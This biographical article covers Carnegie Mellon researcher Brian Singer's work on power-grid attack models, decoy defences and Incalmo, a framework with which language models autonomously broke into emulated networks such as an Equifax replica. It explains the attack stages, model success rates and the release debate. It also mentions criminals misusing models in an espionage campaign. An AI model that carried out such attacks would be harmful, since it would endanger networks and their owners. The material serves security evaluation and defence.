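# Brian Singer, Carnegie Mellon researcher on AI-driven cyberattacks

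## Brian Singer's position at Carnegie Mellon and his collaborators

Brian Singer is a doctoral researcher in Electrical and Computer Engineering (ECE) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He works on computer and network security, especially software that attacks or defends a network without a person directing each step. The short biography in the mnemonic security podcast's *Brian Singer* also mentions power-grid cybersecurity, cyber deception (defending with fake assets, such as decoy computers or passwords) and the security implications of large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can write, answer questions and produce code or commands. He is a different person from Bryan Singer, who writes on the security of industrial control systems.

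His best-known work is Incalmo, a 2025 study he led with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It tested whether an LLM can attack a whole network of computers, and it drew far more notice than most doctoral projects do, mainly because one of its targets was a copy of Equifax's network. Attackers broke into Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, in 2017 in one of the largest data breaches in the country's history, and congressional investigators later published a detailed account of the attack. Singer's team used that account to build the copy out of virtual machines. An LLM working through Incalmo then broke into it and took its data.

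Carnegie Mellon University announced the result in a press release, and outlets such as TechRadar covered it. Some of the coverage overstated the result. HSToday's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show How AI Can Autonomously Hack Enterprise Networks* described attacks in "real-world enterprise environments", although the target was a reconstruction. Further down, the article quoted Singer's caution that the system "only works under specific conditions".

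### The kind of attack he studies

A small firm might have two computers, each called a host. One is a web server, which anyone on the internet can reach because customers need the firm's website. The other holds the customer database and accepts connections only from inside the firm's network. An outsider who wants the database must therefore go through the web server.

The attacker starts by scanning the firm's public addresses to learn which hosts answer and what software they run. Suppose the web server runs an old program with a published flaw that lets a stranger run commands on it. The attacker uses the flaw to install malware, which connects back to a command-and-control server, a machine from which the attacker can keep sending orders. The attacker now controls one host but has nothing of value. However, the website has to query the database, and a careless administrator may have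 left the database password in a file on the web server. If so, the attacker finds the file, logs in to the database from the web server and copies the records.

The step from the web server to the database is called lateral movement, which means going from one compromised host to another inside the same network. An attack that passes through several computers to reach its target is a multi-host attack, which earlier versions of the Incalmo paper call a "multistage network attack." Real attacks are longer than this one. In *Autonomous cyberattacks*, a 2025 interview on the mnemonic security podcast, Singer described attackers who begin by phishing someone and then work stealthily through 10, 20 or 100 hosts. He also distinguished such attacks from vulnerability scanning. A scanner would report the flaw in the web server without testing whether an attacker could use it to reach other hosts.

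A firm can also pay a red team, a group of people who carry out the full attack with its permission and report the weaknesses they find. Singer argues for automating this work largely because of its cost. He told HSToday that only big companies can afford human red teams, and even they may run a test only once or twice a year.

Before Incalmo, researchers mostly tested LLMs' hacking skill on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. These are self-contained security puzzles, usually on one host, in which the solver breaks in and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. In the two-computer firm, a CTF challenge would cover only the web server. Singer thinks highly of this work, and he took the models' CTF results as a sign that they understood security fairly well. But the puzzles mostly leave out planning between hosts, which means deciding where to go next and giving up on a route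 that leads nowhere. The system needed this planning in one *Incalmo* (2025) run on the Equifax copy. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as its planner, it infected a web server that gave no further access to the network, and it had to try elsewhere before it could reach the 48 databases.

An LLM alone only produces text. To attack anything, it has to be part of an AI agent, a program in which a model chooses actions, receives the results and chooses again. In the small firm, the agent would read the scan results and pick a flaw to exploit. Once the malware had connected back, the agent might search the web server for passwords. If it found none, it would have to try something else.

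### Education and career

Most of the public information about Singer's education and early career comes from what he said on the mnemonic security podcast. He went to Georgia Tech and, while there, did a Google internship for first-year students. He then did malware analysis and worked at some cybersecurity companies, attacking networks as a red-team member. He said he began his doctorate "right out of college", so those jobs probably overlapped with his undergraduate years. By the time of the interview, he had spent five years on his research at Carnegie Mellon, so he began the doctorate in about 2020.

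Singer describes his thesis as systems security research, in which he builds software that makes autonomous attackers and defenders easier to write and test. When he started, a researcher had to program each attacker by hand in low-level code and then build a network to try it on. Singer looked for what many attackers have in common and turned it into ready-made building blocks. He compared the change to moving from assembly code, which spells out each instruction to the processor, to a language like Python. Most of his later projects use the same idea, though he originally intended it for human programmers rather than LLMs.

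The table gives the main dates. *Lujo Bauer's Publications* lists the power-grid paper and Perry with their conferences. The programme of HotSoS (2026), a symposium on the science of security, includes the most recent project.

| Date | Work or event | Singer's co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | Start of the doctorate at Carnegie Mellon | |
| May 2023 | *Shedding light on inconsistencies in grid cybersecurity*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Amritanshu Pandey, Shimiao Li, Lujo Bauer, Craig Miller, Lawrence Pileggi, Vyas Sekar |
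| January 2025 | First version of the Incalmo paper | Keane Lucas, Lakshmi Adiga, Meghna Jain, Lujo Bauer, Vyas Sekar |
| June 2025 | First version of *Perry*, a framework for experiments on cyber deception; at the RAID conference in October 2025 | Yusuf Saquib, Lujo Bauer, Vyas Sekar |
| Second half of 2025 | Founding of a security company | |
| April 2026 | Work-in-progress talk on a leaderboard that sets automated attackers against automated defenders | Lakshmi Adiga, Marko Morrison, Lujo Bauer, Vyas Sekar |

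Singer told the mnemonic security podcast that he had founded the company about three weeks earlier, with money from Pear VC, a Bay Area venture-capital firm. Its field was autonomous AI in cybersecurity, but he had not settled on a product. He was considering emulated networks for evaluation. He was also considering tools that assist a human operator, because he doubted that customers would let an LLM operate unsupervised in their networks. Since founding the company, he has had a commercial stake in the subject, which may influence his forecasts about it.

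In the same interview, the host, Robby Peralta, asked whether to call him Doctor Singer, and Singer answered that he had to wait until November. It is less clear whether he received the degree that month. Bauer's homepage, *Lujo Bauer*, last updated on 23 November 2025, lists three doctoral students who finished that year, but not Singer. This is weak evidence that he had not finished, since he could have received the degree a few days later, or Bauer may not count him as his own student. The HotSoS programme places Singer at Carnegie Mellon in April 2026, but conference programmes often give the institution where authors did the work, even if they have since moved.

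Singer mentioned "my advisors" without naming them, and his formal advisers are not on public record. Bauer and Sekar are the obvious candidates because they are the only people who co-wrote all four projects in the table. His undergraduate subject, the date of any thesis defence and his post as of December 2026 are also not on public record.

### CyLab, Lujo Bauer and Vyas Sekar

Singer does his research at CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's institute for computer security and privacy. It brings together people who hold their posts in departments such as computer science and electrical and computer engineering.

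CTF competitions are a large part of life at Carnegie Mellon. CyLab reported in its 2024–25 review that PPP, the university's hacking team, teamed up with two other groups for the contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention. Twelve teams from a field of more than 2,300 spent three days breaking into one another's systems while protecting their own. That format is much more complex than the single-host puzzles researchers had been using to test LLMs, so Singer's complaint about CTF challenges applies to those puzzles but hardly at all to a contest like this.

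Bauer and Sekar direct the Future Enterprise Security Initiative within CyLab. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *When LLMs autonomously attack*, the initiative supported the students who worked on Incalmo. The two professors study defence as well as attack. A Carnegie Mellon account of their work covers both the study of AI attackers and one on deception as a defence, and urges the United States to invest in autonomous cyber operations to protect critical infrastructure.

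Lujo Bauer is a professor of electrical and computer engineering and of computer science. He earned his bachelor's degree at Yale in 1997 and his doctorate at Princeton in 2003. University of Pittsburgh's *Lujo Bauer* also lists him as director of CyLab's Cyber Autonomy Research Center. Much of his research is about people, such as how they choose passwords or what they will accept from a smart home. He also studies adversarial machine learning, or how an attacker can fool a learning system. In one well-known project, he and his colleagues 3D-printed a pair of eyeglasses that made a face-recognition program identify the wearer as a specific other person.

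Vyas Sekar's field is closer to what Singer builds. He is the Tan Family Professor of electrical and computer engineering, with a courtesy appointment in computer science, and works at the intersection of networks, systems and security. His Carnegie Mellon profile includes energy-grid security among his topics, which fits the subject of Singer's 2023 paper. Sekar earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2010, after a degree at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. He also co-founded the company Rockfish Data and is chief scientist at another, Conviva.

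### Keane Lucas and the link to Anthropic

Keane Lucas, the Anthropic researcher on the Incalmo team, also came from Carnegie Mellon. He served in the US Air Force as a cyberspace operations officer, and Bauer lists him among his own doctoral students, with a 2024 degree in ECE. At Carnegie Mellon, Lucas studied machine-learning programs that detect malware. A 2021 paper he wrote with Bauer and others was about defeating these detectors by altering a program's bytes, and papers from 2023 and 2024 were about training detectors to resist such manipulation. He is now on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, where, according to InfoconDB's *Keane Lucas*, he stress-tests the cybersecurity capabilities of AI models.

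Lucas and Singer were friends before they collaborated. Lucas had worked one cubicle away from Singer and knew his research. Singer told the mnemonic security podcast that Lucas called him in his first week or two at Anthropic to ask whether an LLM could use the tools Singer had been building for human programmers. They built a prototype in a week or two. To their surprise, the LLMs made significant progress in attacking the test networks, at a time when models were struggling with such tasks. Singer then spent three to six months trying to understand why it had worked. This timeline is consistent with Lucas finishing his doctorate in 2024 and the first version of the paper appearing in January 2025.

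Anthropic gave the team credits to run its models and advice on getting the most out of them, and later published its own summary of the study. The company therefore helped with an evaluation that included its own products. Singer says Anthropic wanted to measure whether a model could do harm once released and whether it needed guardrails. It is hard to say which way the company's interest would push the results, since a model that attacks networks well is both a warning about the product and a demonstration of its ability. Still, the study was a joint project, not an outside audit of Anthropic.

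### The student co-authors

Lakshmi Adiga has worked with Singer on both Incalmo and the leaderboard. She was an ECE undergraduate during the Incalmo study and a senior supervised by Sekar when the leaderboard project was presented at HotSoS in April 2026. The title slide of that talk, *The Cyber Autonomy Arena* (Singer, Adiga and colleagues, 2026), has an asterisk beside both of their names, which by convention marks an equal contribution. The symposium's page for the talk, *Establishing Systems Level Competitive Leaderboards for Network Security*, includes only Adiga's biography, so she probably gave it. Her own research is on self-managing network defences.

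Meghna Jain was a master's student in ECE when she worked on Incalmo. Yusuf Saquib is the second author of Perry, which he wrote with Singer and the two professors. Bauer's publication list doesn't give Saquib's degree programme or position. Marko Morrison joined for the leaderboard project. The HotSoS programme lists him under Carnegie Mellon, also without a degree programme or position.

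## Research on power-grid threats and on decoys as a network defence

Singer's first major paper examined how much damage a cyberattack could do to the electricity grid. Researchers had reached opposite answers for what was supposedly the same attack. *Shedding Light on Inconsistencies in Grid Cybersecurity* (Singer, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) traced much of the disagreement to researchers' choice of grid and attacker models.

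### MadIoT and the survey of experts

The best-known dispute is over MadIoT, short for "manipulation of demand via IoT" (Internet of Things). Air conditioners, water heaters and ovens draw a lot of power, and owners can now control many of them over the internet. An attacker who took over enough of these devices could turn them all on at once.

Grids store very little electricity, so supply has to match demand continuously. A sudden jump in demand slows the generators, and if they slow too much, protective equipment disconnects them, which leaves even less power. A smaller jump may leave the generators running but overload a power line. When that line fails, its power shifts to other lines, and some of those may fail too.

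In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) introduced the attack and simulated both outcomes. On a small model of the grid in the western United States, a 30% rise in demand, which would require about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters, shut down every generator. On a model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak, a rise of only 1%, or about 210,000 air conditioners, set off a cascade in which 263 lines failed and 86% of the load lost power.

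Other researchers doubted that real grids were so fragile. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, re-examined the attack with a focus on the grid's protections. A summary of the dispute from Carnegie Mellon University cites later work in which a 1% rise had no effect and a 10% rise had very little. (The summary gives the original blackout threshold as 2%, but the figure Soltan and colleagues report for Poland is 1%.)

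Singer's team asked 18 grid-security experts to estimate how likely MadIoT and three other attacks were and how much harm each would do, both in normal conditions and in an emergency. One was false data injection, in which the attacker alters sensor readings so that the control room has a wrong picture of the grid. The other two were takeovers of power plants and of the substation circuit breakers that connect and disconnect lines. The experts disagreed about all four attacks, and their average confidence was below 25% on many of the estimates. Eighteen people are too few to establish what the field as a whole believes.

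### Five faults in the models

From the survey and earlier studies, the team proposed five causes:

1. Many studies use unrealistic grid layouts. Operators run real grids to the N-1 standard, under which the grid must keep working after any single line, generator or transformer fails. Some test grids don't meet that standard, or have too little spare generation.
2. Researchers often give the attacker implausible powers, such as control of every sensor or breaker in a region.
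3. Most analyses cover too few situations. They assume a grid in its normal steady state and leave out emergencies.
4. Simulators omit processes that keep a real grid stable. Examples are the use of reserve generators, droop control (generators adjusting their output automatically as the grid's frequency changes) and load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest.
5. Other simulators include these processes but get them wrong, for instance by making droop control faster or stronger than it really is.

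These flaws bias the results in different directions. A test grid that fails the N-1 standard could collapse after one ordinary fault, so almost any attack on it looks devastating. Droop control that works too well hides attacks that would succeed in practice.

To check their explanation, Singer and his co-authors built a modelling framework and found that all five factors significantly affected the outcome of the four attacks. On realistic layouts, MadIoT was much less feasible and needed many more devices than earlier studies had suggested. Substation takeovers became much more feasible in emergencies, and might need significantly fewer substations than researchers had thought.

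In the Carnegie Mellon University summary, three of the co-authors, Bauer, Pileggi and Sekar, recommend that researchers publish validated grid models that meet the N-1 standard, with realistic demand, generation and reserves. They also want studies to use shared rules for simulating droop control and load shedding, assume attackers with plausible capabilities, and routinely run tests under emergency conditions. They say researchers should follow an attack from the break-in to its physical effect, since many studies cover only one half, and that academics and industry should agree on common benchmarks.

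Sande-Ríos, Canal-Sánchez and colleagues say Singer's paper motivated their 2024 study, *Threat analysis and adversarial model for Smart Grids*, which classifies grid attackers by goals, knowledge and capabilities and compares the classification with real incidents.

In *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) counted the equipment that a real attacker could reach, instead of assuming a hypothetical attacker. They found 66,379 solar-power devices exposed to the internet. On the Hawaiian island of Oahu, 571 exposed and vulnerable devices controlled 41.1 megawatts of generation. In a model of the island's grid, an attacker who controlled all 571 could overload any of 6 lines out of 89, and could push the voltage below 80% of normal at 18 of the 37 connection points. Voltages stayed above the lower limit if the attacker controlled less than 40% of the 41.1 megawatts.

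By the standards of the 2023 paper, this study is a clear improvement on the MadIoT studies because its attacker is realistic and its model includes droop control. However, it leaves out load shedding and covers only the steady state, not the first seconds after an attack. Its figures are also upper bounds, calculated separately for each line and connection point, so no single attack would achieve them all. The study also doesn't show that the original MadIoT result was right, because it examines solar devices, which affect the supply of power, while MadIoT involved household appliances, which affect demand.

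### Why decoys are hard to test

Singer and his co-authors moved from attacks to a defence, cyber deception, in their work on Perry. Their concern was much the same, whether a security claim still holds when the network and the attacker are realistic. In the two-computer firm described earlier, the administrator could leave a false database password on the web server. No employee has any reason to use it, so anyone who tries it is probably an intruder, and the attempt wastes the intruder's time. A decoy host, or honeypot, works the same way.

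How well decoys work depends on where they are, what the attacker already knows and what the defender does when someone touches one. Some researchers study these questions in abstract turn-based games, but such games leave out key features of real networks. Other tools attack real machines, but they rely on low-level commands and details such as the address of each decoy, so an operator would have to rewrite every attack and defence for each network.

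Perry lets the operator write a strategy in general terms, such as "scan", "move to this host" or "deploy a decoy password". An action planner turns each instruction into low-level commands. To steal data, for example, the planner finds the shortest route out of the network and picks a transfer protocol. Information coming back goes through an observability module, which reduces network traffic and system logs to simple events such as "a host used a decoy password".

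Two more modules keep strategies independent of any one network. The environment state service tracks the hosts, so a strategy can request a random host without specifying its address. The attack graph service maps possible routes between hosts and adds to the map whenever the attacker finds a new password.

The operator also describes the network's layout, the data worth stealing, and each host's setup and flaws. Perry then builds the network out of virtual machines. This took 35 to 97 minutes for each of the team's five test networks of 20 to 50 hosts. After that, Perry could restore a network from saved copies in about one to seven minutes, which made repeated experiments practical.

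### One scenario step by step

The team's copy of the Equifax network has two web servers with the software flaw that the real attackers used. Its 48 databases are on a second network, and a file on one of the web servers contains the passwords to all of them. The attacker in this scenario is a script that follows the published account of the breach. It scans for web servers, breaks into them, searches them for passwords, tries every password it finds and copies any data it reaches.

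The defender uses what the team calls layered deception, scattering decoy hosts and decoy passwords around the network. The passwords work, but they lead to decoy hosts full of fake records. Since the attacker tries every password, it also breaks into these hosts and wastes time stealing the records. The decoys delayed the attacker by 49%.

The same defence delayed a "targeted" attacker, used in place of the script, by an average of only 2.5%. This attacker starts with leaked information about the network's layout, goes to the databases first, and touches the decoys only after it has taken all the real data.

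The operator could also add a rule in Perry that whenever a host contacts a decoy, the defender restores both machines to a clean copy, which removes the attacker's malware. Coding a complete defence of this kind took 44 lines with Perry and 467 without it, and coding the Equifax attacker took 94 lines instead of 1,596.

The reductions in code length were similar elsewhere, though the published figures are inconsistent. In one set, Perry shortens attackers by a factor of 16.9 to 26.9 and defences by 6.8 to 14.3. In another, the ranges are 13.1 to 22.2 and 6.0 to 12.7. Both sets may somewhat overstate the reduction, because the team produced the longer versions by automatically expanding its own Perry code, and a programmer working from scratch might have written shorter code. In a small test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, wrote three working defences with Perry's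 commands, but its code with the lower-level tools failed to run.

### Results from 55 scenarios

Singer's team ran 55 combinations of attacker, defence and network. The five attackers were all hand-written programs. Two were the Equifax script and the targeted attacker. A third explored the network depth-first, following each new lead before going back to older ones. A fourth kept a spare foothold in case it lost a host, and the fifth copied the methods of DarkSide, a ransomware group.

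Passive decoys slowed many of these attackers but seldom stopped them, because the attackers were fast enough to explore every route. Defences that reacted to an intrusion thwarted many of the attacks. Detection also mattered a great deal. The team added a tool that records system calls, the requests that programs make to a host's operating system, to spot contact with decoys. The table shows the average share of the attacker's goals achieved over three trials in two of the networks, the Equifax copy and one modelled partly on the breach of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company.

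| Network | Attacker | No decoys | Layered decoys | Layered decoys with system-call monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax copy | Depth-first | 100% | 86% | 3% |
| Equifax copy | DarkSide copy | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Colonial Pipeline-inspired | Depth-first | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Colonial Pipeline-inspired | DarkSide copy | 100% | 100% | 40% |

Even against the best defence in the table, attackers on the pipeline network got roughly half of what they wanted. On that network, a mix of decoy hosts and fake passwords delayed an attacker 18% more than layered deception did, but on the Equifax copy the two were equally effective.

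Leaking false information about the pipeline network's layout slowed the targeted attacker by 54.5%. Concentrating the decoys around the industrial equipment slowed the attacker by a factor of 3.2, but made less important hosts easier to break into. That trade-off may suit a pipeline company but not a firm whose office computers hold its secrets.

The team presented these findings as illustrations of what Perry can do and did not expect them to hold on every network. Perry cannot test a defence against an attack nobody has thought of, such as one that uses an unknown software flaw. Large networks are also expensive to emulate, and the team estimated that a similar set of experiments on 10,000 hosts would cost $50,594 in cloud computing. The team left a fuller treatment of human activity for future work, so it is unclear how often an employee would stumble on a decoy and cause the defence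 to wipe a working server.

### Decoys against AI-driven attackers

In a Carnegie Mellon University article, Bauer and Sekar made the stronger claim that well-deployed decoys can delay intruders and "help defeat most of these AI-driven attackers". In context, "these" refers to the attackers in Incalmo, where a language model acts through high-level commands much like Perry's.

The Perry experiments did not include such an attacker. Only one of the attackers used a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote commands directly, received the output and tried again. It stole data in 2 of 10 runs with no decoys in the network, and failed in all 30 runs against three kinds of deception, ten runs for each.

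These numbers are less decisive than they look, because the model usually failed even without decoys. If decoys made no difference, there would still be about a 6% chance that both successes fell among the ten undefended runs. The model's behaviour is better evidence, since around 90% of its commands went to decoys, which clearly distracted it.

The claim is easier to defend if "AI-driven" covers any automated attacker, since reactive defences did stop many of the hand-written ones. But a single language model that succeeded one time in five on an undefended network is too little evidence for a claim about "most" language-model attackers. Singer's grid paper criticised studies that gave the attacker too much power. This experiment has the opposite problem, because its attacker was probably much weaker than the ones in the claim.

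## Incalmo, a test of whether language models can attack whole networks

Incalmo is the stronger kind of attacker that Bauer and Sekar had in mind. The language model chooses only the broad steps, such as scanning a network or breaking into a host, and ordinary programs carry them out. Models using Incalmo obtained critical assets (the key hosts or data an attacker is meant to reach) on 37 of 40 emulated networks, compared with 3 for the best earlier system.

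### The versions of the paper and Anthropic's part in it

Singer's team posted the first version of the paper in January 2025, with tests on 10 networks. A mid-2025 revision, *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), tested nine models and still used 10 networks. The November 2025 version, retitled *Incalmo*, used 40. There is no public sign that a conference has accepted the paper, but according to Carnegie Mellon University, the team presented an early version at a security workshop OpenAI hosted in May 2025.

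The model credits from Anthropic can't have been worth much, since the team spent only about $3,000 on models from all providers. The company's advice may have mattered more. A security expert at "a leading LLM provider", presumably Anthropic, helped write one of the prompts for models working without Incalmo. That prompt produced the best result any of those models achieved on the 10 networks, so the company's help strengthened the baseline as well as Incalmo.

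### Why the models failed on their own

The team first gave models a machine with hacking tools and a program that ran the commands they wrote. It also tried PentestGPT, an earlier system in which a model breaks an attack into smaller jobs and a person types the commands. PentestGPT obtained nothing on any of the 10 networks. Of the three leading models that worked without a person, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking obtained anything, taking 11 of 25 files on a "chain" network, where each host holds the login for another.

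The researchers drew an attack graph for each network to find out where the attacks failed. Each point on the graph is a state the attacker can reach, such as having found a host or gained control of it, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to the next. The Equifax copy has 246 states, and four models working without Incalmo reached only 0.8% of them, or about two. No unaided model reached more than 30% of the states on any network.

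The researchers then went through the models' commands on two networks, the Equifax copy and the chain. Between 47% and 90% of the commands, depending on the model and network, were irrelevant to any workable route. Some models, for example, tried to guess passwords by brute force or attacked services that had no flaw. Of the commands that could have helped, 6% to 41% contained mistakes. A single mistake could ruin an attack. In some runs, a model scanned a vulnerable host with the wrong settings, saw no flaw and moved on without correcting the scan.

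These percentages depend on a reference solution that the team wrote by hand for each network, so a model that found a different route could appear to be wasting time. The researchers checked the logs for such cases, and most of the networks had only one successful route.

The November version adds two causes. One is fragile control of hosts. An attacker deep inside a network depends on every host along the way, so one lost connection can cut off everything behind it. The other is that the model's context, the text it works from at any moment, becomes overloaded. Scanning and searching dozens of hosts produces so much output that the model can easily miss the one password that matters.

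### How Incalmo divides the work

A model using Incalmo plans in five kinds of high-level task:

- scanning a network for hosts and vulnerable services
- moving laterally to another host
- escalating privileges, which means gaining administrator rights on a host the attacker already controls
- searching a host for data and passwords
- exfiltrating data, or copying it out of the network

A separate program carries out each kind of task. When the model requests a move to a particular host, for instance, the program checks what the attacker has learned about that host's flaws, looks for a matching exploit in a small database, and runs the exploit if it finds one. The model needs no information about how the exploit works. These programs contain no language model, and the team wrote the exploit database by hand.

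Incalmo also tracks the network with an environment state service and an attack graph service, much like Perry's. Earlier tools for drawing attack graphs mostly served defenders and relied on a complete map of the network, which an intruder doesn't have. Incalmo updates its graph during the attack. The model can query either service for the facts it needs, so it doesn't have to keep track of raw output from earlier steps.

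Before an attack, the model receives a description of the tasks and services and a range of network addresses. The prompt also describes the model as an ethical hacker in an exercise, with the goal of reaching critical hosts and taking critical data. The model gets no map and no strategy. If it makes a faulty request, Incalmo returns the error and the model can try again. The attack ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches the time limit, which was 75 minutes in the 10-network tests.

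### The Equifax breach in stages

In one run on the Equifax copy, Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes. The attack went through these stages:

1. The model queried the record of hosts and found that it controlled only its own machine, outside the target network.
2. It requested a scan of the public addresses, which found two web servers.
3. It requested a move to one of them. Incalmo's program recognised the flaw from the real breach and infected the server.
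4. It requested a search of the server, which turned up logins for 48 databases.
5. It used one login to reach a database, had Incalmo search it, and copied out the data.
6. It did the same with the other 47.

The run was not very efficient. Near the start, for example, Sonnet 3.5 tried to gain administrator rights on its own machine, where it already had them.

The records in the databases were fake, and the copy was probably simpler than the real network. Public accounts of the breach don't make clear whether the stolen password file also contained logins for other systems. The team assumed it didn't, so every login in the copy leads directly to something worth stealing.

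### Results on 10 and 40 networks

The networks make up a benchmark called MHBench. The team designed 10 by hand, basing them on real breaches, common office layouts and network shapes from earlier research, such as the chain. A program generated the other 30, each with two to four subnetworks of 7 to 15 hosts. The program marks 30% of the hosts on internal subnetworks as critical and plants known flaws or stray passwords along a route to each one. A second program then confirms that the routes exist.

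The November version scores attackers on three measures. Success means obtaining at least one critical asset, Reliability is how often that happens over repeated runs, and TotalAcquisition means obtaining every critical asset. Suppose a network has 10 critical databases, and five attacks on it take 0, 3, 10, 0 and 1 of them. The attacker has achieved Success, with a Reliability of 60% because three of the five attacks took at least one database. It has also achieved TotalAcquisition, because the third attack took all 10.

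| | 10-network version, mid-2025 | 40-network version, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts per network | 25–50 | 22–50 |
| Networks where Incalmo obtained at least one critical asset | 9 | 37 |
| Networks where Incalmo obtained all critical assets | 5 | 9 |
| Networks where the best earlier approach obtained at least one | 1 | 3 |

Incalmo got at least one asset on about nine in ten networks in both versions, but the share of networks where it got every asset fell from half to less than a quarter. If it still got every asset on five of the hand-built networks, it did so on only four of the 30 generated ones. The headline figure of 37 therefore counts networks where Incalmo got at least one asset, which is a much easier test than getting all of them.

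In the 10-network tests, the team counted the best of five runs, reasoning that a real attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. Individual runs were less reliable. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, reached every target in all five runs on the network inspired by the Colonial Pipeline breach, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in four of five runs on the Equifax copy. No other pairing came close to those rates of complete success. Partial success was more consistent, and both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 achieved it in every run on the Equifax copy.

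Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. The time range is a little doubtful, because a chart caption in the same paper gives 14 to 70 minutes for attacks that took every asset. The ends of the first range match the fastest attack on the pipeline network and the 54-minute Equifax run. Either way, the attacks were far quicker and cheaper than a human red team.

Many of the incomplete attacks ended because the model stopped after reaching one goal, even though the attack graph service could have pointed it to others. The team suspects that models have seen few examples of multi-host attacks in training. On one of the office networks, every model failed outright. The attacker there had to run a second scan from inside the network to find a database management server, but the models went after other targets. The attack graph service contributed to the failure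 because it didn't account for firewalls between parts of a network.

### How much of the success belongs to the model

Hand-written programs did the technical work in these attacks, so the team tested how much each part of the system contributed. Each experiment used either all 10 of the original networks or a few of them.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 ready-made low-level actions. None of the nine models then obtained a single asset on any network. The low-level actions included working exploits, so the models apparently failed because they couldn't combine small steps into a long attack. Sonnet 3.7 Thinking had done better with an ordinary command line, when it took the 11 files.

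Removing the models' access to the support services had a smaller effect, reducing the number of networks with partial or full success by 1 to 5, depending on the model. This probably understates how much the services help, because the programs that carried out the tasks could still use them.

Small models with Incalmo also beat large ones without it. On the chain network, Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo took all 25 files, while the larger Sonnet 3.5 without it took one. Across the 10 networks, small models with Incalmo took everything on five, and large models without it took everything on none. This advantage may not hold against a much stronger model, which might not need Incalmo.

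The researchers also had Sonnet 3.5 do the technical work in place of the hand-written programs, with up to 10 interactions to complete each task. When it replaced all the programs, the system obtained no assets on any of the three networks tested. The system did much better when Sonnet 3.5 replaced only one program. As the program for lateral movement, Sonnet 3.5 had to write its own exploits, and the system still obtained some assets on all three networks. Sonnet 3.5 could evidently do several of the specialist jobs some of the time, but a multi-host attack requires many of them to succeed in sequence.

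The planning left to the model may not have been very hard. Perry's hand-written depth-first attacker captured every target on the undefended copies of the Equifax and pipeline networks, so a simple rule for following up leads was enough there once the high-level commands existed. The models did show real ability in working out their own approach from a general description, but most of the hacking skill in these attacks came from Singer's team.

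Memory could also have helped on the Equifax copy, since the official account of the breach is public. The researchers doubt that the models had memorised solutions, because the same models failed without Incalmo. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a model might have memorised the account but been unable to use it until Incalmo handled the execution. However, memory can't explain the successes on the generated networks, which have no published history.

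### Limits of the test networks

Nobody was defending the networks, so the attackers had no need to hide. In one run, Haiku 3.5 infected all 15 web servers on a network twice before it went on to the databases. This took 35 minutes, and on a monitored network it would have given defenders many more chances to notice the attack. Counting the best of five runs also favors the attackers, because a failed first attempt could alert a real company. In *Work-in-Progress*, her later talk on the leaderboard project, Adiga described early findings in which language-model defenders thwarted language-model attackers.

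All the flaws in MHBench were already known, and the 10-network version contained no Windows machines, which are common in offices. Companies rarely publish details of their networks, so the team built its own from public reports and standard layouts.

A more serious limit is that Incalmo's tools closely matched the test. In the 10-network version, its database held nine exploits, which were enough for the whole benchmark. On a network with a different flaw, the lateral-movement program would have no exploit to use. Anthropic acknowledged in its account of the study that the team had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need new ones to threaten real networks. Singer told CIO Dive that it was unclear how well Incalmo would work on other networks.

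### The argument over open release

The team decided to open-source Incalmo and MHBench, and had a public repository by November 2025. One objection is that criminals can use an automated attacker as easily as defenders can. In its account, Anthropic warns that language models with tools of this kind could lower the barriers to complex attacks. People who lack money or skill could run an attack that costs $15 and needs no expert to direct it.

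Singer and colleagues reply that cheaper red-team exercises would help defenders find weaknesses before an attacker does, and that nobody can design good safeguards without knowing what the models can do. To reduce the risk, they limited the database to exploits for flaws that occur in MHBench. A language model could in principle write new exploits for Incalmo, but the researchers considered this a low risk because models had performed poorly in place of the hand-written programs. They also notified the major model providers so that those companies could add guardrails.

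The limited database makes the released version much less dangerous, but the limit is easy to get around. The team designed Incalmo for others to extend, and suggested Metasploit, a widely used collection of hacking tools, as a source of more exploits. The point about poor performance is based on Sonnet 3.5, and it weakens as models improve.

Guardrails can work when a company controls access to its model. The team couldn't test OpenAI's "o" series, for example, because a safeguard blocked those models from carrying out attacks. But a provider can't control access to a model that an attacker has downloaded and runs privately. The team expects that as open models improve, they will be able to replace the commercial ones in Incalmo.

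Still, keeping the code private would have achieved less than it seems. Skilled attackers already had plenty of exploits, and Incalmo's main advance was to let a model plan in a few broad steps while other software carried them out. Anyone who read the paper could copy that idea without the code.

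## Automated defenders, public statements and results from newer models

No one defended the networks in the Incalmo study. Singer's next project, the Cyber Autonomy Arena, pits automated attackers against automated defenders and ranks both by how well they do. He and four colleagues presented it as work in progress at HotSoS in April 2026.

### The Cyber Autonomy Arena

Anthropic had by then caught attackers using its models in a mostly autonomous espionage campaign, but researchers had no shared way to measure such attackers or check whether a defence would stop one. The abstract of the talk, which is titled *Establishing Systems Level Competitive Leaderboards for Network Security*, repeats Singer's complaint about CTF challenges and applies it to puzzles that test defenders.

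In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a public set of CTF challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and concluded that its existing cybersecurity tests could no longer track progress. Harder challenges would fix that problem, but they would test an equally narrow range of skills.

A score from an undefended network can mislead too. In the Perry experiments, good defences nearly stopped some attackers that otherwise took everything.

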